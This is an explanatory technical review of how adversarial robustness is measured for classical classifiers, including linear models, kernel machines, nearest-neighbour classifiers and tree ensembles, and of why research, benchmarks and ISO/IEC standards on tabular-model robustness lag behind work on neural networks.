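No model is the most robust against every attack. Biloš and colleagues designed the first and fourth attacks to exploit the way foundation models compare a new row with the training rows, and they conclude that such models are "uniquely sensitive" to them. The conventional network's results fit that conclusion. XGBoost's don't, because it lost more than either foundation model under the first attack and nearly as much as TabPFN under the fourth, even though it doesn't compare rows this way.

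Most of these tests alter the training data. None measures robust accuracy or minimum adversarial distance, which is the smallest change to a test row that makes a given model wrong.

### Why the judge must be the same, and good

A comparison that does search for such changes has another problem, because researchers can test tree ensembles with an exact verifier but usually test large neural networks only with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues' results for single trees on the diabetes data show how misleading this can be. They measured both trees with the exact program and with an early greedy attack by Papernot and colleagues, which looks for a nearby leaf with a different class.

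| | Exact average distance | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.060 | 0.206 |
| Robustly trained tree | 0.203 | 0.397 |

The ordinary tree's true average distance is less than a third of the robust tree's. But if the ordinary tree had been tested only with the greedy attack and the robust tree only with the exact program, the ordinary tree would have appeared slightly more robust, with an average distance of 0.206 compared with 0.203.

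Testing both models with the same attack helps, but the comparison can still mislead because an attack can be much better at fooling one model than another. Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that uses only the model's outputs on the boosted ensembles for the digits 2 and 6. It overstated the ordinary ensemble's distance by a factor of 2.6 and the robust one's by a factor of 1.3. As a result, robust training appeared to increase the distance by a factor of 2.4, when the exact figure was 4.9. The overstatement could easily differ more between a tree ensemble and a neural network than it did between these two boosted ensembles. Rajhans and Khawarey did not use the same attacks on the two kinds of model.

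A tree ensemble and a network can sometimes be ranked without an exact figure for the network. Suppose the tree ensemble has an exact robust accuracy of 60%. If an attack reduces the network's accuracy to 50% on the same inputs, with the same budget and norm, the tree ensemble is more robust, since a better attack could only lower the network's figure further. If the attack leaves the network at 70%, the result doesn't show which model is more robust. Showing that the network is more robust requires proving that more than 60% of the inputs are safe, preferably a good deal more. It is therefore easier to prove that a tree ensemble is more robust than to prove that a network is, and published results that favor trees could reflect this difference.

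## How is robustness measured for other non-neural classifiers?

A decision tree's boundary between classes is made of pieces parallel to the axes. Other classifiers have boundaries of other shapes, and the shape determines how hard it is to compute the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Computing it may take one division, a few small optimisation problems or an impractical search.

### Linear models

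Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) learn in different ways but predict in the same way. Each multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks a class by the sign of the sum:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b.

A change δ to the input alters the score by Σ wⱼδⱼ. To flip the prediction, this sum has to cancel the whole score, whose size |f(x)| is the margin. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

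|Σ wⱼδⱼ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, a change to the input of ℓp size ε can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. Some change always reaches this limit, so the minimum adversarial distance is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. For example, the model f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 25 gives the input (5, 5) a score of 10, so its minimum adversarial distance in the ℓ2 norm is 10/5 = 2.

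| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.43 | (3.57, 3.57) |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2 | (3.8, 3.4) |
| L1 | 4, the larger weight | 2.5 | (5, 2.5) |

Under L∞, the best attack moves every feature by the same amount in its harmful direction. FGSM does this, so no L∞ attack on a two-class linear model is stronger. The formula is also the bound that CLEVER estimates, and it is exact for a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere.

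With several classes, one divides the predicted class's score lead over each rival by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and takes the smallest result. If the features have limits, as pixel values do, the nearest boundary point may lie outside those limits, and the formula then gives only a lower bound.

### Kernel machines

A kernel SVM can draw a curved boundary. It compares the input with stored training examples xᵢ and adds up the similarities K, with positive weights aᵢ for one class and negative weights for the other:

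f(x) = Σ aᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

The common Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

This model is linear in a different space. There is a mapping φ for which K(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z), and in the mapped space the weight vector w has a length that one can calculate from ‖w‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). The distance from φ(x) to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖. But an attacker moves x, not φ(x). Moving x by an L2 distance r moves φ(x) by √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)), and solving for r gives a lower bound:

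minimum L2 distance ≥ √(−ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖w‖²))/γ).

If f(x)² is at least 2‖w‖², no change to x can flip the prediction. Dividing the bound by the square root of the number of features gives a valid but weaker bound for L∞.

The bound can be loose. For example, with a single feature, a positive example at 0 with weight 1, a negative example at 2 with weight −1, γ = 1 and b = 0, the boundary is at 1. The true distance from 0 is therefore 1, but the formula guarantees only 0.53 because the nearest boundary point in the mapped space doesn't correspond to any real input.

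An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. The Gaussian kernel is smooth, so projected gradient descent (PGD) works on classifiers that use it, although it can stall far from the training data, where the kernel values and their gradients are close to zero.

### One nearest neighbour

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training rows and assigns a new input the majority class among its k closest rows. With k = 1, each stored row has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other row. The prediction is constant inside a Voronoi cell, as it is in a tree's cells, so gradient-based tests fail here too. A Voronoi cell's sides are flat, like those of a tree's cells, but they can face in any direction.

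Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, calculate the exact L2 distance for k = 1. For a test input z and a stored row xⱼ of a wrong class, they look for the smallest δ that brings z at least as close to xⱼ as to every row xᵢ of the right class:

‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖².

The squares of δ cancel, so each condition is linear and requires the altered input to be on a particular side of the plane halfway between xᵢ and xⱼ. Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Solving one program for each wrong-class row and keeping the smallest result gives the distance. For L1 and L∞, the programs become linear.

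Suppose the test input is (0, 0), the stored positive rows are (0, 3) and (0, −1), and the only negative row is (2, 3). A changed input is at least as close to the negative row as to either positive row when x1 ≥ 1 and x1 + 2x2 ≥ 3. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. An earlier attack moved inputs in a straight line towards a row of another class, and here it would reach the boundary only at a distance of 1.80. The distances to the two planes also give a quick lower bound. They are 1 and 1.34, and the attacker has to reach or cross both planes, so the minimum distance is at least 1.34.

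For an MNIST digit, about 54,000 stored images belong to a different class. Wang and colleagues start with the closest ones and skip every image whose quick lower bound exceeds the shortest distance found so far, so they solved an average of 2.53 optimization problems per test image. The exact calculation for 100 images took 178 seconds and gave an average distance of 1.49. The quick lower bound averaged 1.37. Moving towards a nearby image of a different class gave an average of 1.85, and attacking a smoothed copy of the classifier gave 1.62.

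### Why more neighbours make it hard

With k = 3, two wrong-class rows must be among the three nearest, and the attacker can choose which two. Every set of k rows can have its own region. With 10,000 stored rows and k = 5, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets, although many of them are never the five nearest rows to any input. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) adds that even searching only nearby regions takes too much computation for real datasets, because each program has so many conditions.

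Wang and colleagues extend their quick lower bound to any odd k without extra computation. To change the prediction when k = 3, two wrong-class rows must each end up closer to the input than all but one of the right-class rows. The bound therefore takes the second-largest plane distance for each wrong-class row, then the second-smallest of these distances. They compared the bound on the digits 0 and 8 with an attack that solves a few well-chosen programs.

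| Average L2 distance | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Best attack | 2.49 | 3.09 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

They call both bounds tight, but at k = 9 the upper bound is 73% higher than the lower. As k grows, the lower bound falls slightly and the upper bound rises, so we can't tell from these results whether extra neighbours make the classifier more robust.

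*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) cites a proof that nearest-neighbour classifiers become robust when k, the number of neighbours, is at least of order √(dn log n), for d features and n training rows. With 25 features and 10,000 rows, that is about 1,500 neighbours if the unknown constant factor is 1, far more than people normally use. The paper also shows that a single neighbour is enough when every input's true class is certain.

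### One attack for neighbours and trees

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) treat nearest neighbours and trees alike, since both divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides and predict a single class in each.

| Classifier | Regions, at most | Sides per region, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 neighbour, n rows | n | n − 1 |
| k neighbours, n rows | number of ways to choose k rows from n | k(n − k) |
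| Tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D |
| T such trees | L^T | DT |

The region-based attack solves a convex program for each region with a different class to find the point in that region nearest to the input. It then returns the closest of these points, which gives the exact minimum distance. For a single tree, this is the same as measuring the distance to each leaf's box. The method is computationally infeasible for a large forest.

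The approximate version searches only the regions that contain the 50 or 100 closest training rows whose label differs from the prediction. Yang and colleagues state that any point found this way is a valid adversarial example. This is true only if the model classifies those training rows correctly, so the attack also has to check each region's predicted class.

For the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the approximate distances were within 0.003 of the exact ones on all nine test datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about the other models, because with one neighbour every region contains a training row. Most cells of a forest contain none, so the nearest misclassified cell may well be empty. On forests, a black-box attack found closer examples than the approximation on three of the nine datasets and tied on a fourth.

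Yang and colleagues also used the attack to test a defence, adversarial pruning, which removes as few training rows as possible so that rows of different classes are at least a set distance apart. For the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, pruning multiplied the exact average distance to the nearest adversarial example by between 1.19 and 4.69. But they averaged only over inputs that each model classifies correctly, so the increase should be reported with the model's accuracy.

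### Altering the model instead of the input

Some classifiers learn a joint probability distribution over classes and features. For these, researchers in Ghent have developed robustness quantification, which measures how far the learned distribution can change before the prediction for a fixed input changes. It is meant to identify predictions that errors in training could easily have reversed.

The simplest case is naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities:

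p(c, f) = p(c) · p(f₁|c) · p(f₂|c) · … · p(f_N|c).

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, let each of these probabilities vary within a neighbourhood of size δ. The robustness value is the smallest δ at which some altered model no longer gives the same prediction. They use three kinds of neighbourhood:

- ε-contamination mixes the learned distribution with a share δ of any other distribution;
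- total variation lets up to δ of the probability move from some outcomes to others;
- χ² divergence limits the squared changes, each divided by the original probability.

Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the word "free" appears in 80% of spam and 20% of other emails. An email that contains the word is spam with probability 80%. Under total variation, the worst altered model lowers both the share of spam and the word's frequency in spam by δ, and raises the two figures for other emails by δ. The prediction flips when

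(0.5 − δ)(0.8 − δ) = (0.5 + δ)(0.2 + δ),

which gives δ = 0.15.

A generative forest is a random forest whose leaves store distributions and whose nodes store the share of the data that goes down each branch. Detavernier and De Bock measure robustness by varying these shares. They work from the leaves to the root, choosing at each node the allowed shares that are worst for the predicted class, and then average the results across trees. Unlike adding up each tree's worst case under a change to the input, this method is exact, because the shares in one tree can change independently of those in another.

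### Do the scores identify unreliable predictions?

To judge such a score, one can reject the inputs with the lowest scores and measure accuracy on the rest. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as more inputs are rejected. Detavernier and De Bock did this on 11 datasets, after removing all continuous features. In the table, "area" is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, and "top tenth" is the accuracy after rejecting 90% of the inputs. The last three rows are standard uncertainty measures, for which the most uncertain inputs are rejected first.

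| Score | Naive Bayes, area | Naive Bayes, top tenth | Generative forest, area | Generative forest, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² divergence | 0.884 | 93.1% | 0.880 | 90.4% |
| Total variation | 0.877 | 91.7% | 0.880 | 90.5% |
| ε-contamination | 0.881 | 92.6% | 0.878 | 90.2% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.882 | 92.3% | 0.871 | 87.8% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.877 | 92.5% | 0.877 | 91.7% |
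| Lead of the top class | 0.879 | 91.4% | 0.842 | 81.5% |

Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best metric, because the ranking of metrics depends on the model, the rejection rate and the scoring method. The small samples behind the table support that caution. Test sets had at most 500 rows, so the top tenth contains at most 50 predictions per run, and the results are averaged over ten runs. The robustness values have a practical advantage over total and epistemic uncertainty, which require training ten more models on resampled data.

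Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities, including ordinary random forests and XGBoost. Their neighbourhood lets the odds between any two events fall by a fraction of up to δ. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the robustness value is

r = 1 − p₂/p₁.

In the spam example the odds are 4 to 1, so they have to fall by 75% before the prediction flips, and r = 0.75.

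Lassance and De Bock found that accuracy rose with this score for all four kinds of model they tried. They also used it to choose between two models for each input. The two versions of this method beat the best single model on 10 and 11 of 15 datasets, but never by more than half a percentage point. They warn that the score may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first, so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

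That warning matters more than their own results suggest. With two classes, r ranks inputs in the same order as the top class's lead over the other, and ten of the eleven datasets in Detavernier and De Bock's study have two classes. In that study, the lead was among the worst scores for generative forests, and the 10% of predictions with the largest lead were less accurate than the 90% with the largest lead. Lassance and De Bock report the opposite order, with r beating ε-contamination on the same kind of forest. Most of their datasets include continuous features, which may explain the difference.

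### Three attacks on three classical models

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest against three attacks. Poisoning changes training labels, evasion changes test inputs, and extraction trains a copy of the model from its outputs. The table shows accuracy for poisoning and evasion and, for extraction, the share of inputs that the copy classifies the same way as the original after 10,000 random queries.

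| Test | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, no attack | 88.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| News topics, 10% of labels flipped at random | 79.6% | 79.1% | 76.3% |
| News topics, 10% of labels flipped by choice | 80.8% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
| MNIST, no attack | 91.3% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 85.6% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 28.8% |
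| News topics, agreement of the copy | 93.7% | 90.4% | 73.4% |
| MNIST, agreement of the copy | 95.3% | 93.0% | 97.4% |

Random label errors barely affect the forest, but it suffers most when the attacker mislabels confidently classified examples. On MNIST, the copy of the forest was the most faithful, so the abstract's description of linear models as easier to copy is true for the news data but not for MNIST.

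The evasion results don't show that the forest is the most robust model at ε = 0.1. A forest has no gradient, so the study altered images to fool a separate logistic regression and then tested them on the forest. An attack designed for trees might reduce the forest's accuracy far below 28.8%. Even this indirect attack lowered the forest's accuracy by 27 points at ε = 0.01, probably because many of its thresholds lie just above zero, the value of most MNIST pixels.

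The study needed no attack for logistic regression because the margin formula gives exact robust accuracy. An exact figure would also have been useful for the SVM, where PGD was slightly less effective than FGSM at every budget. The preprint attributes this to stalled gradients, but one passage exaggerates the gap by comparing PGD at ε = 0.01 with FGSM at ε = 0.02.

### Which scores can be compared?

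Minimum adversarial distances can be compared across classifier families if the norm, scaling and test inputs are the same and each figure is exact. Linear models, one nearest neighbour, single trees and tree ensembles small enough for a solver can meet these conditions. The next table combines exact average L∞ distances from Yang and colleagues with upper bounds from attacks. For the forest, it uses the better of their two attacks.

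| Dataset | 1 neighbour, exact | Tree, exact | 3 neighbours, at most | Forest, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.278 | 0.364 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.204 | 0.383 |
| Covertype | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.181 |

The tree has a larger average distance than the one-nearest-neighbour classifier on seven of the nine datasets. It also has a larger distance than the three-nearest-neighbour classifier on six, including breast cancer and diabetes, because the tree's exact distance exceeds the upper bound for that classifier. The forest has the largest figure in every row of the table, but its figures are only upper bounds. Each model's average also covers a different sample of 100 inputs that the model classifies correctly.

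On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, Wang and colleagues found an exact robust accuracy of 72.9% for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, while an attack reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy to 18.3%. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the network is less robust at this budget, although it makes fewer errors on unaltered digits (1.1% against 3.4%). They don't mention robust training for the network, so the result may not hold for robustly trained networks.

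Robustness values for distributions are not comparable with these distances or with each other. The spam prediction scores 0.23 under ε-contamination, 0.15 under total variation, 0.11 under χ² divergence and 0.75 under Lassance and De Bock's measure. One can compare how well the measures rank a single model's predictions by rejecting the same share of inputs under each.

A high r also does not show that a prediction is robust to changes in the input. In the toy ensemble of three trees, the points (5, 5) and (4.1, 3.1) both score 4.5. If that score is in log-odds, as in XGBoost, both have r = 0.989. Yet the nearest misclassified point is at an L∞ distance of 2 from the first and only 0.1 from the second.

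## Why is there less research on models that are not neural networks?

Researchers have studied robustness far more in image classifiers than in models for tabular data. Their benchmarks and standards also mostly cover neural networks rather than trees. These two facts may have different causes. If banks keep their data private, for example, that hinders research on neural networks for credit scoring as much as research on trees, so it can't explain why trees get less attention than networks.

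### How many papers are there?

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the main count of attacks on tabular models. They searched four academic databases in early 2025, followed citations to and from the papers they found, and checked the top 100 results on Google Scholar. They kept papers that introduce a new attack on tabular models and left out those that mainly propose a defence or test models with existing attacks. This left 53 papers, from 2018 to 2024, with 61 attacks. The yearly number rose until 2021 and then levelled off.

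There is much more research on images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, found more than 400 papers on attacks and defences published over three years at six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning. Most of those at the machine learning venues also tested image models. This count isn't directly comparable with the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, because it includes defences. Defences were the main subject of about 74% of the papers at machine learning venues and 40% at vision venues, so roughly 100 to 240 papers were mainly about something else. Even the lower figure is about twice the number that Dyrmishi and colleagues found over seven years and 46 venues.

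Dyrmishi and colleagues list what each attack needs in their tables, but they don't count how many attacks target each kind of model. Nineteen of the attacks use the target model's gradient, so they can't run directly on trees. Another 24 only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which works on any classifier. The tables don't show how many of those 24 anyone has tried on a tree model.

The tables also show how thoroughly researchers tested their attacks.

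| Practice | Count |
|---|---|
| Tested on one dataset | 12 of 53 papers |
| Tested on two datasets | 22 of 53 papers |
| Tested on three to six datasets | 19 of 53 papers |
| Tested against at least one defence | 19 of 53 papers |
| Tested against more than one defence | 4 of 53 papers |
| Tested whether examples made for one model fool another | 15 of 53 papers |
| Published the code | 21 of 61 attacks |

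The review's closing discussion contradicts two of these figures. It states that most experiments use a single dataset and that 21 attacks have no public code, but 21 is the number of attacks that do have public code. *The Forgotten Domain*, a blog post about the review, gives the correct share of attacks with public code but repeats the claim about single datasets.

The papers rarely use the same data, which is a bigger problem for comparing results. About half of the 61 datasets they use appear in only one paper. Twelve date from before 2010, including the Iris data from 1936, which no one has an obvious reason to attack.

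The count also misses much of the work on trees. The review's reference list doesn't include the attacks on tree ensembles by Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), Zhang and colleagues (2020), Castiglione and colleagues (2022) or Cascioli and colleagues (2024), though the last three groups all tested their attacks on tabular data. Some of these omissions are probably due to the database search, which required the phrase "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", whereas papers on trees often use "tree ensembles", "evasion" and "verification". Following citations could have led the reviewers to these papers, but they either didn't find them that way or screened them out.

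So 53 is too low as a count of attacks on tabular models. Even twice as many papers would be few compared with more than 400 in three years. But because of the omissions, the review can't show how much attention trees get compared with neural networks for tables. *The Forgotten Domain* doesn't show this either, because it lists decision trees, boosted models and tabular neural networks together as models that get far less attention than those for images and text.

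### Benchmarks and competitions

The research gap between trees and networks is easier to see in shared benchmarks. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists three earlier benchmarks that test models under attack: RobustBench and ARES for image classifiers, and DecodingTrust for language models. *TabularBench* covers tabular data and has a public leaderboard of more than 200 evaluations, but every model on it is a neural network. Simonetto and colleagues chose five network designs that they describe as about as accurate as XGBoost on these tasks, and didn't attack XGBoost itself.

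Their results, given in the next table, show what trees lack by comparing accuracy on a dataset of phishing web addresses before and after adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data.

| Network | Ordinary training, accuracy | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, accuracy | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
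| RLN | 94.4% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.4% | 69.8% |
| STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 91.8% |

With ordinary training, the five networks' accuracy on unaltered data differs by less than two percentage points, but under the same attack it ranges from 9% to 58%. Someone choosing between them by ordinary accuracy would not see this difference. Adversarial training moves TabNet from third place to first, but it isn't a safe choice in general, because the same training on credit-scoring data left it with an accuracy of 0%. A bank that uses boosted trees has no comparable ranking to consult for its model.

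The benchmark's attack first follows the gradient. If that fails, it runs a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs and so could also run on trees. The attack almost never succeeded on malware data with 24,222 features. Failed attacks can't prove that a model is robust, though Simonetto and colleagues call all the models "completely robust".

Formal verification of neural networks has had its own annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered verifiers and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. There were 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems, and each problem consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit.

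A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was likely to lower a verifier's score. Because the right answer is usually unknown in advance, when two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input that violates the property. If it could not, the organisers treated the property as true.

Researchers who verify trees have mostly compared tools using models they trained and time limits they chose themselves. Software is less of an obstacle, because Nicolae and colleagues' library already includes a verifier for tree ensembles.

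### Standards and the law

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on measuring robustness, ISO/IEC 24029. Every part is titled "Assessment of the robustness of neural networks".

| Part | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2021 | technical report | overview of methods |
| 2 | August 2023 | international standard | formal methods |
| 3 | December 2025 | draft standard | statistical methods |

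Much of the ISO/IEC guidance on neural network robustness would apply equally well to trees. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as a property of any AI system and describes its testing procedure as suitable for a "neural network (or other technique)". It says it focuses on networks because they are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly due to their non-linearity. A boosted ensemble of several hundred trees is also non-linear and hard to explain.

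Part 2 of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers proving robustness with solvers and abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation works out which outputs a model could produce for a whole set of inputs at once. Both methods also work on decision trees, but the standard leaves trees out, even though their robustness is often easier to prove.

The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists tabular data among the inputs that neural networks handle. One of its methods, measuring how far performance drops when the test data contain noise, works for any classifier. Another, curvature analysis, would probably be useless for trees, because their output is constant inside every cell. ISO/IEC closed the public enquiry on the draft on 28 April 2026.

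Decision trees fall under some broader standards, such as ISO/IEC 25059, which sets out a quality model for AI systems in general and includes robustness as part of reliability. But the detailed guidance on measuring robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029 series is written for neural networks.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between trees and networks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A bank with a boosted-tree credit model will therefore have a legal duty to make it robust, but the ISO/IEC series on measuring robustness covers only neural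 networks. The bank could still adapt most of the methods in that series.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

None of these works surveyed researchers about why they chose to study networks. They document the shortage of benchmarks, the origins of the attacks and the effort needed to write realistic constraints, but the effect of these factors on what people study is conjecture.

**Attacks on images don't transfer to trees.** According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular models adapt an earlier attack on images. The changes are often small, such as an extra step that moves the altered row back to permitted values. Defences also tend to come from work on images. Of the 19 papers that tested an attack against a defence, 18 used adversarial training or a variant of it, and Simonetto and colleagues took their defences from the best performers on RobustBench.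 Someone who works on images can therefore move to neural networks for tables with little new theory, whereas trees require different algorithms.

The lack of a gradient is the only common explanation that clearly applies to trees but not to networks trained on the same data. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues count 32 black-box attacks and 23 white-box ones, so many researchers who work on tabular data already do without the target's gradient. Its absence may make trees less convenient to study, but it doesn't prevent anyone from studying them.

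**Tabular data are often private.** *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that outsiders often have little or no access to a company's training data and models. The participants came from personal contacts, social media and online communities, so they may not be typical. The questions were about access for attackers, and a company that keeps attackers out might still share data with researchers.

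Public tables are plentiful, as the 1,815 datasets in *OmniTabBench* show, but few have documented rules about which rows are possible. Only five datasets met the requirements of *TabularBench* after what Simonetto and colleagues call an extensive review, and those requirements went beyond being public. The data also had to come from a real application, have two classes, and include known relationships between features.

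**Realistic limits on the attacker require expert knowledge.** In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 19 papers explicitly enforce relationships between features, and in 14 of them the researchers wrote the rules by hand. Writing these rules takes work, and one *TabularBench* dataset, on botnet traffic, has 360 of them. An image researcher can skip this work by setting the same limit for every pixel.

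The rules also affect the results. Simonetto and colleagues found that, for networks with ordinary training, robustness to an attack that ignores the rules was unrelated to robustness to one that follows them. Skipping the rules is therefore risky, and the effort of including them may well discourage research on tabular data. But the rules describe the data rather than the model, so including them is just as much work for someone who studies neural networks.

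**The research is scattered.** The 53 papers in the review come from 46 venues. Fourteen appeared at cybersecurity venues, 14 at AI and machine learning venues, and eight at venues for data mining and related fields. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that many of the attacks built on generative networks have nearly the same design but were not compared with each other.

The review's omission of the tree papers is further evidence that research groups overlook each other's work. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the field is largely empirical and has little theory about why attacks succeed or why some models are more robust. Researchers have proved how hard it is to check the robustness of trees, and have designed ensembles for which checking is easy. These results don't fully explain why a trained model is vulnerable, but a review of theory for tabular models should include them. Scattered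 research can be an effect of low interest as well as a cause, because a small field may never attract enough people to form a community.

**There are too few benchmarks.** In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues hypothesize that the lack of standard benchmarks is partly responsible for the slow progress on tabular attacks. The review makes a similar argument, but it isn't independent support, because all three of them also co-wrote the review.

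The lack of research may also explain the lack of benchmarks, since people tend to build a benchmark once enough of them want to use it. One could test whether benchmarks attract research by checking if work on tabular robustness grew after *TabularBench* appeared in August 2024, but the review's search ended in March 2025, which is too early to tell. Even if the benchmark attracts more researchers, they may study only the neural networks it covers.

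### Do trees need more algorithms or a common test?

Research on trees has kept up in some respects. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, research on adversarial attacks against deep learning dates from 2013. Kantchelian and colleagues published an exact method for tree ensembles two years later. Other groups have since developed faster searches and ensembles designed to be easy to verify, so researchers can often compute the exact robust accuracy of a medium-sized boosted model.

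The digits 2 and 6 from MNIST are one of the most common tests for tree ensembles, but researchers use them in such different ways that the models can't be ranked from the published figures. For example, Andriushchenko and Hein used an L∞ budget 20 times as large as the largest that Calzavara and colleagues used for random forests. Each choice suits the method under study.

It is also odd that images of digits became a standard test for trees, since few people would choose a tree ensemble to read handwriting. They were probably popular because they were freely available and already familiar from work on networks. They may make verification look harder than it usually is in practice. Some exact methods slow down sharply with many features, and Grosse and colleagues found that datasets in industry often have fewer features than those in security research.

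A common test for trees could use the rules of VNN-COMP with little change. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, its problems specify a set of inputs, often a box, and the outputs that would count as a violation, and neither requires the model to be a neural network. Trees would have an advantage, because an exact solver could establish the right answers for smaller models in advance.

*TabularBench* could supply the data. Its rules for botnet traffic, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients are all linear, so the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues could search only for rows that satisfy them. The credit-scoring data would be harder to use because its nine rules are non-linear.

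Research on large tree ensembles and on nearest-neighbour classifiers with many neighbours needs better algorithms as well as a common benchmark. A benchmark could measure the gap between the upper and lower bounds on these models' robustness, but narrowing the gap would require a better algorithm.
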